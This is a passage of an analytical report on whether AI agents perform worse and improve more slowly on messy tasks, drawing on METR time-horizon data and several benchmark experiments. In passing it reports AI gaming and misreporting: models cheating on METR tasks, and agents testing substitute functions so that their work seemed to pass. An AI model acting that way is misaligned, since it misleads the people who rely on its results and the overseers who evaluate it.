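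The three factors named as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the direction opposite to the one expected. In the wider set, only one factor had a significant effect in the expected direction. Models did better when known approaches were enough, but this result barely reached significance, and did so on only one of the three metrics. Few factors would have been significant without the adjustment either.

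The researcher still believes that agents have marked strengths and weaknesses, and attributes the null result mainly to the data and method. METR's tasks are all automatically scored and mostly involve software, so differences may be much larger outside the suite. GPT-5.4 rated how much original thinking each task required without seeing model solutions, and the researcher checked only some of its ratings. The success rates are also flawed, because METR gives a run a score of zero if the model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly, and because some tasks use websites that change over time. A different measure of the gap between actual and predicted success gave similar results.

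The researcher also suggests that many factors may matter at once and overlap in complicated ways. If so, testing them separately would miss much of their combined effect.

### Reconciling the two results

The two analyses conflict less than they seem, because METR added its factors into one score and the 2026 researcher tested factors, or small combinations of them, separately. METR's score had a correlation of −0.5 with excess success. If all 16 factors contributed equally and independently, each would have a correlation of only −0.5/√16, or about −0.13. With about 160 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the enlarged suite, 25 tests and a Bonferroni adjustment, a factor would need a correlation of roughly 0.23 in magnitude to count as significant, or more if tasks in the same family behave alike. The 2026 analysis could therefore have missed an effect as large as METR's if it was spread evenly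 over many factors.

The analysis of GPT-5.4's ratings would have had a better chance of finding an effect that came mainly from one or two factors. If two factors were responsible for all of METR's result, each would have a correlation of about −0.35. Missing feedback is an obvious candidate, since the agents of early 2025 visibly struggled without feedback. Several of the factors GPT-5.4 rated concern ways for an agent to check its work, and none of them stood out. That is some evidence against a large effect of missing feedback on the newer models, at least within METR's suite. GPT-5.4 did not rate changing environments or live coordination, so the result has no bearing on those factors.

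Newer models also leave fewer failures to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so METR's formula predicts that it will pass most runs on any shorter task. Evidence about what makes a task hard for it must therefore come largely from long tasks, and METR has measured human completion times for few of those.

The results support the conclusion that the agents of early 2025 succeeded less often on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, for messiness scores from 0 to 8. They do not show which features of messy tasks caused the gap, or whether newer agents have the same weakness. Comparing METR's original messiness scores with the newer models' results would be a more direct test, because it would change the models while keeping the ratings the same. Until someone does that, there is little basis for subtracting 8 percentage points per messiness factor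 from the predicted success rate of a late-2026 agent.

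## Whether agents improve as fast on messier tasks

Between early 2023 and May 2025, agents improved about as fast on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the cleaner half. However, the data are too limited to rule out a large difference, and almost all of the tasks can be scored by a program. Comparisons across benchmarks also show fast progress in most fields, but they share many of the same weaknesses. The main reason to expect the rates to differ is the way companies train agents, and neither kind of comparison tests this well.

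### METR's split by messiness and length

Kwa and colleagues split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a less messy and a messier group, separated tasks under an hour from longer ones, and plotted average success rate against model release date. On tasks under an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The messier group showed no plateau and no sign of much slower progress.

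Messier tasks tend to be longer, so it was necessary to separate the tasks by length. Without this separation, the messier group would include many tasks far too long for any 2023 model, and a slow start on those tasks could reflect their length rather than their messiness.

Witkin points out that no model passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks. This seems to contradict the 40-point rise on the short, messy tasks, which means that success on them ended at 40% or higher. Task length probably explains this difference too, because the messier half also includes the long tasks. A low success rate also doesn't show how fast models improved. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on the messier tasks, so a later model that reached even 30% had improved a great deal.

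The comparison covers only about a dozen models, two of them from 2023. The overall success rate on HCAST was 23% for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, 30% for GPT-4o in May 2024, and 65% for o3 in April 2025. Most of the rise therefore happened within a year, and the absence of a plateau over such a short period is weak evidence about later years.

The tasks in the messier group are also only modestly messy. No task in the suite scores above 8 and the average is 3.2, so many of the short, messy tasks probably score 4 or 5, well below the 8 to 10 of the invented question about two departments' sales figures.

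Kwa and colleagues report no statistical test of whether the two groups improved at the same rate. The uncertainty in METR's main trend gives a rough idea of how large a difference they could have missed. On the original suite of 170 tasks, with models up to late 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 129 to 211 days. The upper limit is 1.28 times the estimate. Halving the number of tasks would widen the interval by a factor of about 1.4 on a logarithmic scale, and comparing two such halves would widen it by 1.4 again, so the ratio between the two doubling times would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues could therefore have missed a difference as large as a doubling time of five and a half months on clean tasks and almost nine months on messy ones.

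One of the paper's main authors acknowledged in a January note for METR (2026) that the team had too little data for some analyses of subsets. Tasks and human attempts were so expensive that the team did only the work needed to establish its main result. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower trends on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried, but they did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

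### Why equal gains in success can hide unequal growth

Even if success rose by exactly 40 points in both groups, their time horizons may have grown at different rates. For tasks of a single length, METR's formula gives the number of doublings in the horizon that would raise success from p₁ to p₂:

n = [log(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − log(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / β

The logarithms are natural ones, and β is the slope per doubling of task length. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, four different 40-point gains correspond to the following growth:

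| Rise in success rate | Doublings of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 3.7 |
| 30% to 70% | 2.8 |
| 40% to 80% | 3.0 |
| 55% to 95% | 4.6 |

The success curve is steepest at 50%, so the same horizon growth adds more percentage points there than near 0% or 100%. If success on messy tasks rose from 10% to 50% while success on clean ones rose from 40% to 80%, the horizon on messy tasks grew faster. If success instead rose from 30% to 70% on messy tasks and from 55% to 95% on clean ones, the horizon on clean tasks grew much faster. Over the 28 months that the split covers, the gains in this second case correspond to doubling times of about ten months for messy tasks and six months for clean ones.

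The second case is a real possibility, because the clean short tasks were the easiest in the comparison, so success rates on them were the most likely to approach 100%. Once an agent passes nearly all of a group's tasks, it can keep improving without its score rising much. Agents could then be improving more slowly on the messier tasks even if the gains in percentage points were equal.

The figures in the table were calculated for tasks of equal length, but the basic problem remains when lengths vary. If the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 64 minutes, a rise from 10% to 50% takes 4.3 doublings and a rise from 40% to 80% takes 3.7. The slope β could also differ between the two groups. If it were 0.4 on messy tasks, a rise from 10% to 50% would take 5.5 doublings.

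Fitting a separate time horizon to each group for every model would avoid the conversion from percentage points. But it would require many more short, messy tasks than the suite contains, because the fit depends on tasks of every length in both groups.

### What the two kinds of gap do to a forecast

The time until agents reach a given horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

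T = D × log₂(H/h)

D is the doubling time, H is the target horizon, and h is the present horizon. In the original paper's example, o1 was about eight doublings short of a one-month horizon. Halving its horizon would add one doubling, while doubling D would make each of the eight take twice as long, so doubling D would cause a delay eight times as long.

Agents are now much closer to the target of a working month, or 167 hours, on clean tasks. The best agents now manage a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the target is only about two doublings away. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, halving the horizon would delay reaching the target by 3.6 months. If the horizon instead took twice as long to double, the delay would be about seven months.

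The number of doublings agents need to reach a given horizon on messy tasks depends on how far their horizon on those tasks is below their horizon on clean ones. The table starts from a clean horizon of 40 hours and shows how long agents would take to reach a one-month horizon on messy tasks, for several assumed gaps. The fivefold gap is roughly what the 2025 regression implies for four extra points of messiness, on the larger of its two readings. METR found the last two gaps between visual computer use and software.

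| Assumed gap in level | Present horizon on messy tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 7 months | 15 months |
| Fivefold | 8 hours | 16 months | 32 months |
| 40-fold | 1 hour | 27 months | 53 months |
| 100-fold | 24 minutes | 31 months | 63 months |

At the current pace, a 100-fold gap in level delays reaching a target by two years. Halving the pace adds more than two and a half years to that delay, and the added time grows for more distant targets. The slower pace is not an extreme assumption, since it is close to METR's doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The right-hand column therefore shows roughly what would happen if the recent acceleration never extended to messy work.

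The original paper's forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. If progress continued at its average rate since 2019, the central estimate for agents reaching a one-month horizon was mid-2029. If it followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, there was a 50% chance they would reach it by the end of 2027. At the pace of late 2026, agents would reach a one-month horizon on clean tasks in mid-2027.

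Small changes in the assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which each doubling can be easier or harder than the last. According to METR's January note, changing this setting can move the projected arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the 2026 suite, finds that four growth models fit the data equally well, though their predictions diverge widely. The messier half of the suite alone therefore has little chance of settling the shape of the trend.

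### SWE-bench Verified and the problem of time labels

Kwa and colleagues also tested their trend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from large open-source software projects. Progress appeared faster on this more realistic work, with the horizon doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024.

Much of the difference probably comes from errors in the recorded task times. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and sorted the fixes into four broad time ranges. METR had its contractors attempt a few of the tasks to check these estimates. Four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. That is over eight times the 3.9 minutes METR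 had assigned to that label in its analysis. Two tasks labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected.

Time labels that are too short on the easiest tasks make weak models' horizons too short, because weak models succeed mainly on those tasks. Stronger models are less affected, so the trend looks steeper than it is. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks. o1, released 13 months later, had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

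A rough correction shows that errors in the labels could explain the whole difference. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified grew 43-fold, a doubling time of about 73 days. Multiplying GPT-4's horizon by eight, the size of the error in the easy labels, raises it to about ten minutes, close to its horizon on METR's tasks. Growth then falls to about fivefold and the doubling time rises to about 167 days, compared with 180 days for the same two models on METR's suite. The correction is based on only four tasks with very different times, and METR timed nobody on tasks labelled 15 minutes to an hour, the range that contains o1's horizon. Even so, it makes the 70-day figure poor evidence that agents improve faster on realistic work.

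SWE-bench Verified also lacks much of the messiness of ordinary software issues, because its creators kept only issues that were well specified and that a program could check. If its trend matched METR's, that would show that progress carries over to tasks with a real-life source, but it would be little evidence of progress on work with unclear goals, changing surroundings or a need for a person's judgement.

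Witkin argues that METR's own time labels have a similar flaw. The people METR timed often worked outside their specialities, and specialists might finish long tasks much faster but short ones only slightly faster. In that case, the recorded times would exaggerate the range of task lengths, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate. Witkin adds that some of the tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training, so scores on those tasks could rise without a matching gain in skill.

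METR's defence, given in the January note, is that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would not affect the estimated doubling time much. For example, suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and gradually become five times too long for the longest. The range of 10,000 contains about 13 doublings, and the error accounts for just over two of them, so the true doubling time would be about a fifth longer than the estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, an eightfold error fell within a much narrower range of task lengths and distorted the estimate far more.

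ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR on this point, since none of its changes to how human times were treated moved the doubling time by more than 10%. But METR's January note reports a colleague's concern about recent growth. Most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. This concern is stronger for any trend for messy tasks alone, because they tend to be long and cover a narrower range of lengths.

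### Trends across nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same approach to nine existing benchmarks, including METR's own suite. The researchers ran few new experiments. They combined published scores with measured or estimated human times, then fitted a horizon for each model. If a benchmark published only an overall score, they assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

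For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were much shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential. On its current estimates page, METR still describes the trends in other fields as similar, with different absolute horizons.

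The computer-use result is the best example of agents performing worse on one kind of task while improving at a similar rate, but messiness may not be why they perform worse. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, found that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Agents would have the same trouble with a clean task that required precise clicking. Better vision could close much of the gap without agents becoming any better at handling vague goals or changing circumstances.

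The similar growth rate is also uncertain. METR checked its method for estimating trends from overall scores against more detailed data on three types of benchmark, and the method gave a steeper trend each time. On a set of programming problems, for example, success depended much more strongly on task length than the method's slope of 0.6 implies, so the method overstated modest progress as a large rise in the horizon. METR lacked the detailed scores needed to estimate OSWorld's slope and describes its uncertainty about that benchmark as high. Progress on computer use may therefore have been slower than the comparison suggests.

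Tesla's driver-assistance system improved the slowest, with its horizon doubling only about every 20 months, and it probably faced the messiest conditions. Driving has several of METR's messiness factors, since traffic changes constantly, a driver must respond to other people in real time, and one mistake can be irreversible. If the difference in pace came from messiness, it would be a clear case of a gap in trend. The ratio between a horizon that doubles every four months and one that doubles every 20 grows more than fivefold each year.

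But driving differs from METR's software tasks in too many other ways for the comparison to support that conclusion. The Tesla system is not a language model with tools, it works from cameras at high speed, and the data come from a single company. METR also measured it differently, by the time between failures. A better comparison would test the same agents on driving-like and static versions of one type of work.

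Witkin argues in a comment at Transformer that the nine benchmarks do not independently support METR's trend, because many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies tune their models heavily for all these benchmarks. If the same errors affect every benchmark, agreement between them adds little evidence. The objections about unrealistic tasks and tuning are more serious for messy work, since they would leave the benchmark trends intact but make them a poor guide to anything else.

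METR concedes much of this. All its evidence except the driving data comes from benchmarks, which are nearly always cheap to run and score and therefore easy for companies to train on. METR says it does not know whether performance on benchmarks and real tasks differs by a constant factor or in its rate of improvement. It also suspects that people tend to publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Few people would use a benchmark on which models scored zero for five years, so fields with slow progress could be missing from the comparison.

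### Training on work that a program can check

The strongest argument for a growing gap is about training. Reinforcement learning requires vast numbers of scored attempts, which a company can easily generate for a coding problem with tests. For the sales question, a manager would have to read each explanation, and managers might disagree about which one was useful. Choosing a new research direction is an even harder case, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

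This argument implies that agents should improve fastest at work that resembles their training. Greenblatt similarly describes agents' main strength as tasks whose results are easy and cheap to verify. GPT-5.4's regrading of METR's tasks showed no significant effect of this kind, but all the tasks compared were either somewhat or very easy to verify.

The timing of recent progress fits the argument. METR's January 2026 release put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019, and the faster period coincides with heavy use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

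Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this way of working. This is weak evidence for the training argument, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the new generation of reasoning models and could easily have missed a change in pace. If the result holds, it would suggest that even a small departure from the training setup can matter, since the problems are in machine learning, a field that AI companies care about a great deal.

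If messy work had missed the acceleration entirely, its doubling time would have stayed at seven months while that of cleaner work fell to 3.6 months. From the start of 2024 to November 2026, that gives about five doublings for messy work and nine and a half for cleaner work, so any initial gap would have grown roughly 24-fold. Anyone who tests several generations of agents on work that a program cannot score should be able to see a change that large.

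METR's split by messiness does not test this prediction, because a program can score the tasks in both groups. The groups differ in features such as information seeking and irreversible mistakes, but automatic scoring, the most relevant feature, is almost constant. The split does cover the first part of the faster period, when companies introduced models trained by reinforcement learning. Both groups improved quickly then, so the benefits of this training reached tasks with messiness scores of up to 8.

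Agents could also have improved equally fast on messy and cleaner tasks so far without improving at all on the parts of a task that training neglects. Suppose a task has a checkable part, such as reconciling two sets of sales figures, and a part that calls for judgement, such as deciding what the manager needs to know, and the agent must succeed at both. If its success rate stays at 60% on the judgement part but rises from 20% to 90% on the checkable part, its overall success rate rises from 12% to 54%. That 42-point gain looks like rapid progress on messy work, but the overall rate can rise only six more points, to 60%, until the agent's judgement improves. A plateau would appear only after the agent had nearly mastered the checkable part.

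The opposing argument is that training on checkable tasks also teaches skills that are useful elsewhere, such as recovering from errors, keeping track of a long plan and deciding what to look up. METR's comparison of failed runs provides some support, since o1 was much less likely than GPT-4 to keep repeating a failed action. Kwa and colleagues also noticed large improvements on tasks where the agent had to understand its own limitations or beat an opponent's strategy. Competition with an opponent is one of the 16 messiness factors, so progress was not confined to the cleanest tasks.

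A little evidence comes from work that people graded. On the issues from METR's own code repository, the average score rose from about 6% for GPT-4o to 29% for o1, but all of the gain came from two fixes that each took a maintainer five minutes.

Companies could also extend reinforcement learning to messier work by using AI models as graders. A model that could tell a useful explanation from a useless one could score thousands of attempts without a manager having to read them. But such a grader needs some of the judgement that the training is meant to produce. In METR's November 2026 tests, according to Newsroom America, models that scored philosophical arguments still fell short of human performance. That result covers one unusual subject at one date and does not show how fast graders are improving. It suggests, though, that automatic grading of open-ended work was still unsolved when agents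 could already finish week-long software tasks.

METR's January note describes a related difficulty in measuring the gap. Companies can train agents on any automatically scored task, so to build a benchmark that did not overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would have to create more realistic scored tasks than the companies do. As companies make their training tasks more realistic, the tasks in a benchmark that looks messy today may be like clean tasks for the next generation of agents.

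A gap in trend could be temporary even if the training argument is right. Kwa and colleagues considered that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost from the easiest gains in training agents, after which growth would slow, though they thought further acceleration more likely. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Agents would then stop improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, even if their progress on messy tasks continued at the same rate. The latest doubling time of about 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet on tasks that a program can score.

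A slowdown might appear sooner in the trend at higher reliability. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the choice between them hardly mattered. A commenter on the forum post argued that the two trends had since diverged, with the 80% horizon returning to its older, slower trend after o3. Another commenter noted that users need greater reliability when they cannot easily check the work or when failure has serious consequences, both of which are typical of messy tasks. Other commenters thought that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates, which would also make the trends appear to diverge. More recently, Naam reported that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

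## Experiments that make the same task messier

METR's regression compares tasks that differ in messiness but also in topic, length and the accuracy of their recorded human times. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by changing one feature of a task and running the same agent on both versions. A consistent change in success must then come from that feature, so the experiment measures its separate effect, which a score that adds up 16 factors cannot do.

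Making a task messier may also make people take longer to complete it, so researchers would have to time people on both versions to separate the effect of messiness from that of length. METR did this in one small experiment, and the result surprised its researchers.

### Scrambling the file names

Kwa and colleagues modified an HCAST task in which the agent searches nested folders of documents for a particular fact. With the original prompt, the agent has to find how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". To make the task messier, the researchers replaced the folder names with random integers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" or "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the prompt, leaving only a request for the answer to a question in one of the files.

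People took 24 minutes on the original task and 53 on the messier version, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. METR's formula, with o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, predicts a drop from about 60% to 43%. The change therefore moved o1 from 26 points below its predicted success rate to 7 points above it.

The original prompt misled o1 by calling the document the "AR report" when its actual name was "ARA report". When o1 searched the files for "AR report", as it often did, it found nothing and then guessed. Without that phrase to search for, it looked more broadly and found the report more often. The change probably made the task harder for people, because anyone browsing the original folders could see that "ARA report" was the document in question, and they had much more to read once the names were gone.

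Tasks that are messy for people are not necessarily messy for agents, and a prompt that looks clean can contain a detail that misleads only agents. A rater using METR's 16 factors would have had little reason to give the original task a messiness point for a slightly wrong name.

The experiment is weak evidence for more general claims. Kwa and colleagues changed the names and the prompt together, so scrambled names might have hurt o1 if the prompt had stayed the same. They used one task, reported results for one model, and presented this variant as the most notable of several. They made about a hundred runs. If they split these evenly between the versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gain runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 35. The explanation based on o1's searches is more convincing than the percentages.

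### Removing information from the instructions

Researchers have tested missing information more than any other form of messiness. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) set a pattern for later studies by having agents try to fix 500 software issues with the full description, with only a summary, and with a summary plus a simulated user who knows the missing details. The models in that study never asked the user anything unless their prompt told them to.

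Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, used a language model to remove information from task instructions. The model picked out details that seemed important and hard to guess, then deleted one or two of them. For example, one task asks for a spreadsheet with headers in a particular shade of sky blue. In the altered version, the agent must colour the headers without being told which colour to use. The researchers altered tasks from three existing benchmarks and tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

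| Benchmark | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of these drops partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They tested many altered versions and kept a fixed mix. For MCP-Atlas, half of the versions they kept were ones where agents had failed every attempt in these trials. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 14% of that half, 73% of the versions with mixed trial results, and 90% of those where agents had reliably filled the gap themselves, for an overall score of 47%. At the same rates, it would have scored 70% if a fifth of the versions had come from the hardest group and half from the easiest. The researchers also chose original tasks that several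 of these models could pass, which raises the scores for full instructions.

How a detail is removed also matters. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 30% of the versions with a detail deleted, but only 19% of those with the detail replaced by a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong guess, while a deletion makes it easier to notice that something is missing. o1 had similar trouble with the "AR report", where a poor clue did more harm than no clue.

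Studies differ on which information matters most. In *AM-Bench* (2026), task completion fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear or missing, by 51 when the context was, and by only 2 when constraints on how to do the work were. Overall success, which also depends on following the constraints, fell in all three cases. In LHAW's MCP-Atlas tasks, by contrast, removing constraints was among the most damaging changes, and removing context hardly mattered. But the context result covers only 12 versions, and LHAW has a separate category for data sources and file locations, some of which may count as context in *AM-Bench*.

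A large drop when agents cannot ask is not necessarily a weakness of the agents. Nobody could work out the right shade of blue from the altered instructions, and none of these studies reports how people did on the same versions. The fairer test is how much agents recover when someone can answer their questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) ran this test with newer models, which had to build software from scratch for a client who had left out some of the requirements:

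| Model | Complete requirements | Incomplete, but agent can ask | Incomplete, no contact with client |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 49% | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 39% | 5% |

By asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 62% of the loss and GLM-5.3 Flash recovered 52%. On MCP-Atlas, the older models in LHAW recovered 56% on average. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures don't suggest that newer models are much better at finding out what they need to know.

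Much of the difference between models comes from whether they ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, about what it had achieved with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its score did not improve. How often a model asks also depends on the prompt. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

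Agents seem to find it harder to ask for missing information when the gap is not visible at the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), missing or contradictory information becomes apparent only as the agent works, and no leading model achieved more than a fraction of the score it got with full information. Some agents never noticed the gap, and others noticed it but still went ahead with a mistake. Training a fairly small model with rewards for good questions led it to ask better ones and complete more tasks, including in a field the training did not cover.

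Real users often leave details out of their instructions. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 64% of real requests to coding agents state only the problem, compared with 2.5% of the problems in two standard benchmarks. Only 5% of real bug reports describe the desired behaviour, the detail that most helps agents fix bugs, compared with 74% in the benchmarks. Removing details from benchmark tasks therefore makes them more like real requests, although real users can often answer questions.

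### Noise and a running clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on scenarios in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, taxi bookings and other apps. The researchers grouped most of the scenarios by the ability they test. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved 69% of the scenarios that require a series of actions and 40% of those that require adapting to events such as a friend's reply. This comparison has the same weakness as METR's regression, because the two groups contain different tasks. In other parts of the study, though, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the conditions.

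One of these changes was to add noise to 160 scenarios. Tools failed at random or changed the command format they accepted, and irrelevant events, such as spam emails, arrived during the work. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31% of the scenarios with no noise, 35% with a little, 24% at the default level and 8% at the highest. Other models also got worse as the noise increased. The small rise with a little noise is probably due to chance, since a single run of 160 scenarios has a standard error of almost 4 points. The experiment cannot show whether broken tools or distractions lowered performance more, because both increased together.

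The other change concerns time. In some scenarios, the agent must act at the right moment, such as by ordering a cab if colleagues have not replied after three minutes. An action counts only if it comes between five seconds before and 25 seconds after the expected time, and the simulated clock normally keeps running while the model thinks. Froger and colleagues repeated these scenarios with the thinking time removed:

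| Model | Thinking takes no time | Clock runs during thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 34.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 could therefore identify the right actions in at least a third of the scenarios but was too slow to carry them out. Raising its reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered its timed score from 5% to zero, but raised its score on the untimed series of actions from 32% to 69%. Letting agents issue several commands at once barely changed their timed scores, so the way the researchers ran the models does not seem to explain the failures.

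These results are for models from 2025, and Froger and colleagues did not test whether successive generations lose less. More capable models could lose more under a running clock if their gains come from longer thinking. Faster computing would help, but it would not make them better at judging time. People might struggle too, since those who tested the scenarios could solve all of them but took longer than every model, partly because of the interface.

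Gaia2 also gives a rough indication of how well agents work through other agents. For some scenarios, the researchers replaced the phone's apps with agents that the main agent had to instruct by message. GPT-5 with high effort solved 18% of these, compared with an average of 48% over the five main groups of scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model, solved 9% of the scenarios with agents and averaged 7% over the main groups. The comparison is loose because the scenarios with agents are a subset of the main ones and may be harder or easier than average. It suggests that needing to coordinate lowers a strong agent's score more than a weak agent's, which has little room to fall.

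### New requirements and withheld feedback

Users often change or extend a request after seeing the first result. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 recent models on 61 software tasks, each in three ways. The agent received the requirements all at once, in stages, or in stages with reports of anything that did not work. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three.

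| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Every model did better when the requirements arrived in stages than when they arrived all at once, although a changing request sounds messier. One likely reason is that the stages divide the work into smaller pieces and let the agent respond to each separately. Later stages also only add requirements. The experiment does not test the kind of messiness that arises when a user reverses an earlier decision or asks for two incompatible things.

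Withholding the failure reports lowered performance by 12.5 points on average. Part of that drop may come from having fewer attempts, because each report also gave the agent another chance to revise its work, up to twice per stage. A version in which the user only said "check your work again" would separate the effect of the information from that of the extra attempt.

The strongest and weakest models lost the least when they worked without the reports. GPT-6 Astra completed only two more tasks with the reports than without them, because it made fewer mistakes that needed reporting. Hy3 also completed two more, but it received about twice as many reports and still failed most tasks. An agent that does almost as well without feedback may therefore not need it, or may be unable to use it.

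Removing the reports does not consistently hurt newer models less than older ones. Without the reports, GPT-5.6 Sol completed five fewer tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed two fewer. The drop was eight tasks for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, ten for Hy4-Preview, and two for the older Hy3. With only 61 tasks, a few chance results could account for some of these differences.

The failed runs help explain why feedback matters. In 75% of them, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a substitute, such as an internal function that worked while the feature itself did not. METR had seen similar problems with agents from early 2025. Telling the agent about a failure did not reliably lead to a fix, and only 15% of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after two rounds of correction.

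The effect of feedback can be much larger when the agent cannot easily see what happened. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs to make a simulated drone handle objects. They succeeded in 32% of attempts with the most basic feedback and in 48% with a record of how the program had run. Success rose to 75% when they could also inspect the scene from new angles and test why an attempt had failed. The experiment covers only six tasks.

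### How the effects compare

Percentage-point drops are hard to compare because a fall from 31% to 8% is much more serious than one from 90% to 67%, though both are 23 points. METR's formula, which has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, can put them on a rough common scale by converting each drop into how many times longer a task would have to be to lower success by the same amount.

| Change to the task | Agent | Before | After | Same effect as making the task |
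|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements missing, no questions (*SWE-Clar*) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 85 times longer |
| Requirements missing, questions allowed (*SWE-Clar*) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 49% | 4 times longer |
| High noise (Froger and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 31% | 8% | 7 times longer |
| Clock runs during thinking (Froger and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 8% | 5 times longer |
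| Failure reports withheld (Feng and colleagues) | 12 models | 64% | 52% | 2 times longer |
| Default noise (Froger and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 31% | 24% | 1.5 times longer |
| Requirements in stages (Feng and colleagues) | 12 models | 40% | 52% | 40% shorter |
| Names scrambled, vaguer prompt (Kwa and colleagues) | o1 | 34% | 50% | half as long |

The conversion applies a slope from METR's tasks to very different work, so only large differences between rows are informative. Missing requirements hurt performance the most if the agent can't ask anyone about them, but asking questions removes most of the effect. The noise results show that the amount of noise can matter as much as the type of mess. Two of the changes helped agents, although both would seem to make a task messier. These results support neither the equal weights in METR's score nor the expectation that every factor makes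 a task harder.

The experiments relate to five of METR's 16 factors. The missing-information studies cover information seeking and, where the goal is unclear, scoring that the instructions do not fully describe. Withheld feedback corresponds to having no ready way to check an answer. Gaia2 covers changing environments and, more loosely, real-time coordination. Its match with changing environments is imperfect because its noise includes broken tools as well as changes in the environment.

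None of the experiments isolates the other 11 factors:

- scarce resources, tasks that are hard to reset, and irreversible mistakes
- opponents who exploit weaknesses, and effects whose cause is hard to identify
- novel situations and real-life sources
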